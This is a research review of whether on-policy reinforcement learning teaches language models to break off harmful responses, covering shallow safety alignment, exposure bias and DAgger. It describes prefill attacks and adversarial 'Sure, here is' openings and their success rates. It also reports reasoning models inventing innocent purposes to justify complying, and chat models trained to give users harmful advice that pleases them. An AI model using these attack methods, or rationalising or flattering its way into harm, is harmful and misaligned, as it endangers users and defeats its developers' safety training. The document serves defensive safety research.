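# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning teaches language models to recover from harmful prefixes

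## Recovery from a harmful prefix, and why training data rarely shows it

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal usually starts with the first word. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, compares how two versions of a model respond when asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. The version with full safety training answers "I cannot fulfill your request" and explains why. An earlier version writes the whole email, from subject line to signature, including a story about a robbery.

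Suppose the safety-trained model's answer has already opened with that subject line and greeting. The model can write the rest of the email, or it can break off and decline. The opening is a harmful prefix, meaning the beginning of a response (or of the reasoning before a response) that has started to comply with a harmful request. Switching from a harmful prefix to a safe ending is called recovery, or late refusal. Safety-trained models are good at refusing at the first word but much worse at recovering, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, one of the main methods of safety training, improves recovery.

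### Where harmful prefixes come from

The most direct source of harmful prefixes is prefilling, in which a user writes the first part of the model's response and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) on their own machine can do this. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that harmful prefilling worked on all 50 open-weight models they tested, though less well on some reasoning models. Adversarial prompts work indirectly, by leading the model to write the harmful prefix itself. The attacker looks for wording that makes the model likely to start with an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is".

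Harmful prefixes also occur without an attacker. A model normally samples each token at random, so it will occasionally produce a bad opening. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The counts include only finished answers that a judge model rated harmful. They leave out responses that began badly and then recovered, so harmful prefixes must be at least as common as the counts suggest, and probably somewhat more common.

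Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which leaves many more places for errors. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had received extra training on subjects like mathematics or code. Given a harmful request and no adversarial prompt, these models often invented an innocent purpose in their working that the user had never mentioned, and then complied. For instance, the working might claim that a question about stealing card details came from a security professional testing a shop's defences. In more than 85% of such cases, the working had also correctly stated that the request was harmful. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) reports that a flawed premise inserted into the working by someone else also easily sways the answer.

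### How a model learns to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by sampling one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse them.

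In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. At each position, the model is given the request and the earlier tokens of the example response, and training raises the probability of the next token in that response.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then samples its own responses, called rollouts. The reward model scores each whole rollout, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this response-level tuning with the per-token updates of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A more important difference for recovery is that RLHF in this form is on-policy,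 meaning that the model trains on text it has just produced, whereas SFT trains on text that somebody else wrote.

Meta began safety training for its Llama 2 chat models with human-written demonstrations. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then wrote safe responses, following guidelines to address any immediate safety concern first. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF.

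To find out what such training changed, researchers compare the next-token probabilities of two models at the same point in the same text, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum, over all possible tokens, of P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the first and second models give the token. It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. For example, if a safety-trained model gives 99% to a refusal word, its base model gives it 5%, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.9 (using natural logarithms).

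### Exposure bias

SFT trains a model to continue correct text, but in use the model continues its own text, including mistakes it was never trained to handle. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and expected the errors to accumulate. They proposed training on the model's own samples with reinforcement learning, and pointed to a similar idea in imitation learning, the field that produced the DAgger algorithm. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) later analysed the problem in imitation-learning terms and found that the errors do accumulate and make the text worse.

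*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether errors accumulate as a language model generates text. It describes a test in which a model had to continue four kinds of opening: real text, the model's own samples, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulate, the scrambled openings should lead to badly distorted continuations. The test did not show this, and the paper argues that models can often recover.

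That may well be true of ordinary text, but it offers little reassurance about safety. A model that recovers after a string of shuffled words is returning to fluent prose, which it learned in its original training. Half a scam email is already fluent prose, and its natural continuation is the rest of the email. To recover, the model has to depart from the text so far, and it has to learn to do that somewhere in training.

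Human-written examples are unlikely to show recovery from a harmful prefix. An annotator who has to supply a safe reply to the scam-email request will refuse from the first word, not draft three sentences of the scam and then apologise. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in SFT data generally, it is unnatural for people to write a refusal after a harmful opening. The paper's earlier preprint (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) includes some artificially constructed examples of this kind and calls the resulting text "not even coherent in natural language". SFT data therefore contain many refusals that directly follow a harmful request but almost none that follow a harmful prefix. This is an extreme form of exposure bias, because the training examples leave out the histories on which a model would have to practise recovery.

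### Shallow alignment

One would expect safety training on such data to act mostly on the start of a response. Qi and colleagues measured this and found that the training changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

A model can look safe even if it cannot recover from a harmful prefix. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the harmful answer never appears in ordinary testing, but the second probability can stay at one. In that case, the model will complete the harmful answer whenever something puts the first token in place.

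For the main measurement, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo (one with its safety behaviour disabled) write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then computed the KL divergence between a safety-trained model's predictions and its base model's at every token of these answers. For both open-weight models they tested, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. A short way into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions looked much like the base model's.

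A second experiment tested how little it takes to make a base model appear safe. The safety-trained models nearly always open their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The team prefilled phrases like these into the base models' responses, let the models continue, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the results were harmful.

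| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful responses | Gemma-7B base, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's response with five words of refusal brings its score close to that of a safety-trained model, because the base model can already continue a refusal. Training that only made those five words likely would therefore produce a very good score on the benchmark.

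In the third measurement, the team did the reverse and prefilled the safety-trained models with the first tokens of the harmful answers. The attack success rate, the share of continuations that GPT-4 rated harmful, rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 2024 preprint reports rates of 42.1% after five prefilled tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Nearly three quarters of the rise comes from the first five tokens, which is consistent with safety training mainly affecting the start of a response.

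The evidence covers only two model families and relies on one automatic judge. The harmful answers came from a third model, so they are not the bad starts Llama or Gemma would produce on their own. Some of the other 43% of continuations at forty tokens may be real recoveries learned from safety training. But the Llama base model, with nothing prefilled, also gave a harmless answer about 31% of the time, perhaps by wandering off the subject, and without a prefilled base model for comparison there is no way to tell these two cases apart. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as established that current safety-trained models differ from their base models almost only in the first few tokens.

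The measurements do not show why alignment ends up shallow or which stage of training is responsible, because they compare models only before and after SFT and preference training combined. For SFT there is now a fairly good explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that base models assign to each next token in ready-made refusals and ready-made harmful answers. In both cases the probability rises sharply after the first few tokens and then stays high. A model learns little from tokens it already predicts confidently, so the training signal falls mostly on the opening. The paper's proof assumes near-certain prediction, but the measured probabilities level off at around a half, so the result holds only approximately for real models.

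RLHF is harder to explain. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that, under the standard objective, the reward's training signal at any position depends on how much the choice of token there can still change the expected harm. Once the opening has settled whether the answer is harmful, later positions get no signal at all. This condition does not hold for a model that sometimes recovers, because its opening leaves the outcome undecided. Qi and colleagues' briefer explanation is that a model that always refuses hardly ever samples a harmful opening for the reward to penalise. In a footnote to their preprint, they leave the connection with exploration in reinforcement learning to future work.

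On-policy reinforcement learning could teach a model to recover from harmful prefixes because the model trains on its own text. When it begins a harmful response, it can learn from the reward to recover, much as a robot trained with DAgger learns to correct its own mistakes. But a model that already refuses at the first word almost never begins a harmful response, so it may have too few examples to learn from.

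## The case that reinforcement learning does what DAgger does

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a way of training a machine to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to deal with a weakness of plain copying. In one test, they trained a learner to play a kart-racing video game by predicting a human player's steering from the screen image. The learner kept falling off the track, which floats in space, and more laps of demonstrations did not help. The human's laps were all very similar and contained no examples of getting back on course after a mistake.

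DAgger supplies those examples by letting the learner drive:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through every state the learner reached and marks the right action for each.
4. These labels join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. The learner retrains on the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

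After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner that only copied the program often got stuck against an obstacle. The DAgger learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it learned to get out once the expert's labels covered that position. Like an annotator who refuses a harmful request at the first word, the planning program was too good at the task to produce the situation that the learner had to escape from.

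### What one mistake costs

Ross and colleagues compare worst-case bounds for the two methods. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the learner's error rate per step, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. For plain copying, ε is the error rate in the states that the expert visits, and the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes for up to T more steps.

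If ε instead measures errors in the states the learner itself visits, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, or every step wrong, while uTε with u = 1 is just 1. The first figure is an upper bound, and if a first mistake made every later step wrong as well, the learner would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because an error rate of 1% is harder to reach when the states include those caused by the learner's own mistakes.

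DAgger's advantage over plain copying depends on u. The kart game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a fall has little lasting effect. If a fall ended the race, u would be close to T, the second bound would also come to 100, and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than plain copying's. Harmful text varies in the same way. A scam email that breaks off after the greeting has done almost no damage, so a model gains a lot by learning to stop there. An answer that gives away the one dangerous fact in its first sentence has already done nearly all its damage, so learning to refuse in the second sentence helps little.

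### The same parts in a language model

Arora and colleagues described text generation as imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking an action adds that token to the text. Training on example text corresponds to copying the expert, and generating text corresponds to the learner acting on its own. Their evidence that errors build up comes from having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When the model always chose the most probable token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been without build-up, and with random sampling it was 39% higher. These figures are rough because the "expert" was a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia.

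Safety training has the same parts as DAgger. The state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and a harmful prefix is a bad state. SFT provides the demonstrations. In RLHF, the rollout is the learner's run, and the reward model replaces the expert.

On this reading, RLHF should fix exposure bias, the problem Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to address. They took part of their algorithm, MIXER, from DAgger. MIXER first trains a model on correct text in the ordinary way. It then lets the model write the last two or three words of each sequence, scores the result, and gradually moves the switch-over point earlier until the model writes everything. MIXER beat ordinary training on all three tasks, by 16.2 to 13.0 on summarising news, 20.7 to 17.7 on translation and 29.2 to 27.8 on image captions (the scores measure overlap with reference texts). Reinforcement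 learning from a random start made no progress, so the model had to be fairly good before it could learn from its own output.

These gains could come from training on the model's own words or from training directly on the score used in the test, since MIXER does both. Arora and colleagues object that this line of work, including MIXER, never showed that reducing exposure bias caused the improvement.

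The stronger part of the case is that reinforcement learning depends on how a response ends. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes an algorithm called GRPO that uses simple arithmetic. The model writes 16 responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

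Suppose a model samples 16 responses to a prompt asking for a scam email. Fourteen refuse at once, one writes the whole email, and one starts the email but breaks off and declines. If a safe response earns 1, a harmful one earns 0, and the reward model counts the late refusal as safe, the average reward is about 0.94. The finished email gets an advantage of about −3.9, and the other fifteen responses get about +0.26 each. The update makes the model less likely to continue a half-written scam email and more likely to break off. The model thus practices recovering from its own bad starts, as it would with DAgger. DeepSeek's safety training could have provided this practice, since its safety reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning.

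### Revising wrong steps in mathematics

The best evidence that such practice works comes from mathematics. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT beforehand. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, so nobody showed the model how to reason. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working grew much longer, and partway through training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. In one example it stops in the middle of a derivation and goes back to the original equation. More than four in five of its early attempts at such problems ended in a wrong answer, so it had many mistakes to practise on.

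A model can write "wait" without correcting anything. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured correction directly by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then had to continue. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after an error in the model's response to accuracy after the same error in the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that reached the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error would reach it about 21% of the time after an identical error planted in its own response. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative.

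Since Tsui inserted these errors, the test works like a prefilling attack that uses a math error instead of harmful text. The result suggests that practice on a model's own mistakes carries over to mistakes inserted by someone else. Recovery from a harmful prefix would need the same kind of transfer.

It is less clear how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 worked examples taken from reasoning models' output, and this alone reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% on average, without any training. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, reached the right answer 57% of the time after a planted error in its own response, and 90% with "Wait" added. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 91%.

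So the ability to correct errors was mostly there already, and training made the model use it. Ordinary SFT data do little to encourage this. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in five widely used datasets and found that the typical example contains none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reinforcement learning helps by producing corrections that human writers leave out, which SFT can then teach to other models. Refusal could work the same way, since base models readily continue a refusal once its first few words are in place.

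Reinforcement learning may not create the ability to self-correct in models that lack it. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then showed them their own wrong solutions to 100 problems from each of two mathematics sets. The models did not learn to correct themselves. The paper also cites evidence in favour of on-policy training from Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that models that had learned self-correction through SFT could fix the errors of the base model that supplied their training examples, but not their own.

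A model can also improve without learning to recover from its errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a small model on solutions to school-level word problems, with errors planted in varying shares of the solutions. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt, but GRPO then raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption. The model could have improved by fixing its wrong steps or by no longer making them, and final accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters in mathematics, but it matters a great deal in safety because an attacker can supply the harmful opening.

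### A score is not a label

The reward model is in one respect a poor substitute for DAgger's expert, because it gives a single number for the whole response instead of the right action in each state. Ranzato and colleagues considered it generally intractable to work out the best next word after an arbitrary stretch of model-written text. An earlier method avoided this problem by always training the model to write the word at the same position in the reference sentence. For example, if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again.

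Reinforcement learning avoids such nonsense because it doesn't specify a correct word. It raises the probability of the word the model sampled if the score was above average, and lowers it if the score was below. In the formula that Ranzato and colleagues give, lowering one word's probability also raises the others, each in proportion to the probability it already has. Halfway through a scam email, the words with high probability are mostly other ways of continuing the email, so those are the words that gain the most.

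The model therefore gets a clear example of recovery only when it happens to break off a harmful response. If it does so after one harmful prefix in 1,000, it has to write roughly 1,000 harmful prefixes to get one example, while DAgger's expert would provide an example at every one of them. Even then, training reinforces the recovery only weakly. In the GRPO example above, the response that broke off got an advantage one fifteenth the size of the penalty on the finished email, which was the same advantage that each of the fourteen ordinary refusals got.

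### Old samples

The analogy is also loose because the two methods use data differently. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that DAgger trains on every run so far, while most reinforcement learning fits only fresh data. If a DAgger learner gets stuck against an obstacle once, that example stays in its dataset. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, trained on them once and moved on to the next batch. With this approach, a language model that learned something from a harmful prefix early in training won't train on one again unless it writes another.

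Keeping old data may matter less than this suggests. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, applied DAgger's idea to a program that answers complex questions by fetching documents one after another. On questions that need four documents, 70% of the states it reached at the third step already contained a wrong document. They trained the program on its own states, with the right next document as the label, and it recovered from its mistakes far more often. DAgger keeps old states, but they discarded theirs in every pass and collected new ones. Collecting new states was important, because states collected only once helped little more than artificially corrupted ones, which gave about half of the full gain.

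But safety training lacks two features of their set-up. Half of the training states in every pass still came from correct histories, partly to cover situations that the program had stopped reaching. The program also made so many mistakes that each new collection was full of them, whereas a model that refuses nearly every harmful request would collect almost none.

### Whether interaction helps at all

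*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner often gains nothing by training on its own states, contrary to what the case so far assumes. The paper studies plain copying with the logarithmic loss, which SFT also uses. It assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly and, like a language model, uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the T² then disappears. The excess cost is at most proportional to R log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total cost of a run, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. No interactive method can improve on this bound for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to undo.

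The proof works by counting whole runs instead of steps. If one run in 100 departs from the expert at any point, and every departure ruins all 100 steps, the average excess is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Plain copying then does as well as DAgger did in the earlier example, without learning to recover.

This result seriously weakens the usual argument for DAgger, but weakens the argument about harmful prefixes much less. The bound concerns the learner's average performance when it runs on its own. A model that goes wrong in one of every 100 responses does well on that average whether or not it can recover from the error. An attacker who prefills the response puts the model in that rare situation every time, and the bound doesn't cover that.

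Interactive labelling can still beat plain copying under some conditions. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count the cost of labelling single states, whereas Foster and colleagues count whole runs. They prove that a version of DAgger then beats plain copying as long as an interactive label costs well under R/u times as much as an ordinary one. With R = 100 and u = 1, an interactive label could cost many times more than an ordinary one and still be worthwhile. In simulated robot control, their method matched or beat plain copying on several tasks with half as many labels. Counting by state seems the natural choice for refusals, since an expert only has to mark the point where the model should break off.

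Foster and colleagues give further exceptions, which they admit are somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to correct, so a learner does better to give up on imitating the first move and practise correcting it. Refusal may be a bit like this, since it can be hard to tell from a cleverly disguised request that the answer will be harmful, and much easier once half a scam email has been written.

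Another of their exceptions is a task in which one state reveals which expert the learner should copy. The expert never visits that state, so demonstrations don't include it. DAgger misses it too, because it only labels states the learner reaches while trying to imitate the expert. A method that deliberately steers the learner there solves the task after a few runs. A harmful prefix may be such a state for a model that already refuses at the first word.

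## The case that an aligned model rarely samples the prefixes it needs

Qi and colleagues argue that RLHF is shallow because the reward scores only the model's own responses. A model that has learned to open every answer to a harmful request with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it can "hardly receive any penalty" for having learned only a few refusal words. A better reward model would not change this, because it would still have almost no bad responses to score.

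Their figures for finished models fit the argument. Stock refusals opened over 96% of both models' answers on HEx-PHI, so only about 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 330 answers and 11 of Gemma-7B's opened any other way. Most of those other openings were harmless too, since GPT-4 judged none of Llama's answers harmful and 2.1% of Gemma's, or about seven. If Meta had run one more round of RLHF on the 330 requests, with one response to each, there would probably have been nothing for its reward model to penalise. The figures don't show how common harmful openings were earlier in training.

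### How quickly harmful prefixes run out

Suppose a model starts a harmful response in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and training samples eight rollouts per request. The chance that a group of eight contains a harmful prefix is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸, or about 0.08%. A million rollouts make 125,000 groups, and about 100 contain a harmful prefix. A batch of 8,192 rollouts, the size DeepSeek used, would contain fewer than one harmful prefix on average, even if every request in it were harmful.

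The rate of harmful prefixes also falls as training succeeds. In the simplest case, the first token decides everything. The model opens harmfully with probability p and then always finishes the harmful answer, for a reward of 0, while a refusal earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) shifts the log-odds towards refusal by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) at each step, so when p is small, p falls by roughly ηp² per step, where η is the step size. Each halving of p takes the same number of harmful openings as the one before, but twice as many rollouts. Getting from 10% to 0.01% takes about ten halvings, and the tenth needs some 500 times as many rollouts as the first. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets most of the harmful prefixes early in training and very few later.

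A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for current open models, and for many requests the true rate is lower. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, 82% of the requests got no harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 tries, so its rate on each of those is very probably below 3 in 10,000. To estimate lower rates, they built unsafe versions of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled from those, and reweighted every response by how likely the original model was to write it. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender about once in 7 million tries. Estimates that low are rough. But even if harmful prefixes were ten times as common as finished harmful answers, a million rollouts on that request would contain only one or two.

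### Groups that agree

GRPO, the algorithm in the scam-email example, learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If all eight rollouts refuse and earn 1, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a version of GRPO modified at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that such groups became steadily more common during training on mathematics, as the model solved more problems in every rollout of a group.

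*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G rollouts in a group earn 1. GRPO's update is proportional to this standard deviation. With eight rollouts, it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when one rollout differs from the rest, and 0 when all earn the same reward. A single harmful answer among eight thus produces an update about two thirds as large as an even split would, so GRPO responds quite strongly to rare failures, but only when it samples them.

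DAPO addresses this by discarding every group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and sampling until the batch is full. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. The number of extra rollouts depends on how many groups the filter rejects. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of the GRPO groups had identical rewards, and the filter needed 1.866 times as many samples. If a model opens harmfully once in 10,000 rollouts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts would pass. Filling DAPO's batch of 512 groups using harmful requests would then take about 5 million rollouts instead of 8,192.

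Developers are unlikely to do that much sampling. If the training data also include mathematics or coding, the filter will fill the batch with problems from those subjects that the model still sometimes fails, and safety training will in effect stop. A developer may not notice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises logging the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step, because learning can stop while the other statistics look normal.

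Group scoring can also fail to reinforce a recovery when one happens. Suppose seven rollouts refuse at once and the eighth starts the scam email, breaks off and declines. A reward that depends only on whether the response ends safely gives all eight a 1, so the update is zero. In the earlier example, the late refusal earned a positive advantage only because another rollout in its group had written the whole email. To reinforce a recovery, GRPO needs at least two harmful prefixes in the same group, one that ends badly and one that doesn't. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of eight contains two harmful prefixes about once in every 29 million rollouts. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, compares a rollout with a learned estimate of the expected reward, so it can reinforce a recovery without a second harmful prefix for comparison, though the model still has to write the first one.

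Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) seem to have run into this problem in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, where they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Before training, 15.4% of its responses to harmful requests in their test were unsafe. GRPO with 30 training requests and eight rollouts per request showed no learning. With 1,000 requests, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, indistinguishable from the starting point. During training, they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, because they worried that it would otherwise answer the hardest ones harmfully every time, leaving GRPO no reward differences to learn from. They think the prompt instead made the model refuse in all eight rollouts for many requests, so every rollout got the same top reward. They did not record how many requests had identical rewards across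 rollouts, so this explanation remains untested.

A method that doesn't depend on differences in score within a group did better. It makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each copy on a batch of requests, and moves the model's weights towards the better copies, with a penalty for drifting far from the original. Using the same 30 requests, it brought the unsafe rate down to 9.9%. But it generated 90,000 responses in training while GRPO generated 19,200, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group scoring.

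### Safety training as a buffer

The same mechanism can help a developer when the reward is wrong. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes training 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using rewards that could favour harmful advice. In one of its three settings, Therapy Talk, the model plays a therapy chatbot. One user drinks to cope with stress at work and asks whether to have a glass of wine now. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply by how much it would please them. Half of the users want encouragement, and for them a harmful reply can score well, though so can a kind and careful one. A separate judge scored how strongly the replies encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the researchers measured how much higher this score was for the users who wanted encouragement than for the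 others.

In Therapy Talk, larger models learned less harmful behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. To test whether size itself protected them, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the same training to the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. They conclude that safety training acts as a buffer. On-policy training can reinforce only what the model already writes, and a safety-trained model seldom writes the harmful reply that would have earned a high reward. Chat models differ from base models in more than their safety training, however, so the comparison does not fully isolate its effect.

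Training on text from another source can get around the buffer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning on incorrect answers, one with safety training and one that its developers had trained to answer everything. Both became similarly misaligned. The setting is very different from Therapy Talk, and Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so no experiment has compared the two kinds of training directly. But the contrast fits the idea that the protection comes from what the model samples.

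The buffer would block recovery for the same reason. A model learns to break off harmful answers only by starting some, and safety training has made those starts rare. Learning to recover requires two unlikely events in a row, a harmful start and then a turn back, whereas learning to give harmful advice requires only one, a harmful reply that pleases the user.

The two cases also develop differently over time. In Therapy Talk, a harmful reply that scores well makes further harmful replies more likely, so the buffer against bad advice can fail after a few unlucky samples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in harm for the first half of training, but harm then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models. In safety training, the reward punishes harmful answers, so each one makes the next less likely, and the shortage of harmful prefixes gets worse the better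 the training works.

Two other details limit how far the study's findings generalize. Each run used only 3,000 rollouts, five for each of 600 prompts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, such a run would most likely contain no harmful replies, so part of the protection may come from short training. The pattern also reversed in the other two settings. When the chatbot had no therapist role, or when the harm consisted of agreeing with the user's politics, larger models learned more harm, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Safety training seems to limit exploration only of behaviour it has taught the model to avoid. It has done this most thoroughly for plain harmful requests, which are also the requests after which a model would need to practise recovery.

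### Making harmful prefixes more common

The argument depends on harmful prefixes being rare. The simplest way to make them more common is to begin reinforcement learning early, while the model still answers many harmful requests. Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, to test the versions of OLMo 3 7B released after each training stage. The base model answered 39.0% of the requests harmfully. SFT cut this to 3.0%, training on ready-made pairs of better and worse answers then raised it to 5.3%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%. So when reinforcement learning started, the model still answered about one request in 19 harmfully, far more often than the 1 in 10,000 assumed above.

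That is a serious objection to the strong version of the argument, in which the model never samples a harmful prefix during RLHF, but it applies less well to recovery. By the start of RLHF, SFT had removed nine tenths of the base model's harmful answers. If the usual account of shallow alignment is right, it did this mostly by changing how responses begin. Anything the model learned about recovery from the remaining harmful answers would also have to last through the rest of training, with few new harmful prefixes to reinforce it unless the developer stored and reused the old ones.

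Another option is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often. If the model has to choose between a refusal and a harmful opening, and the harmful opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a temperature of 1.3 raises that probability to about 1 in 1,200, while 0.7 lowers it to about 1 in 500,000. Latif and colleagues sampled their GRPO rollouts at 0.7 with top-p set to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If the refusal word alone has more than 95%, the model cannot sample a harmful opening at that point. Some training set-ups may therefore sample harmful prefixes even less often than the model's own probabilities suggest.

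Raising the sampling temperature can roughly double the share of harmful answers, perhaps a little more, before the model stops writing coherent text. For the OLMo 3 version that had only received SFT, the share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0 and rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, the text became incoherent.

The wording of the request matters much more. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a request about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with one of the rewrites. At the higher rate, about 93% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one harmful answer and almost none would be entirely harmful, which is close to ideal for GRPO.

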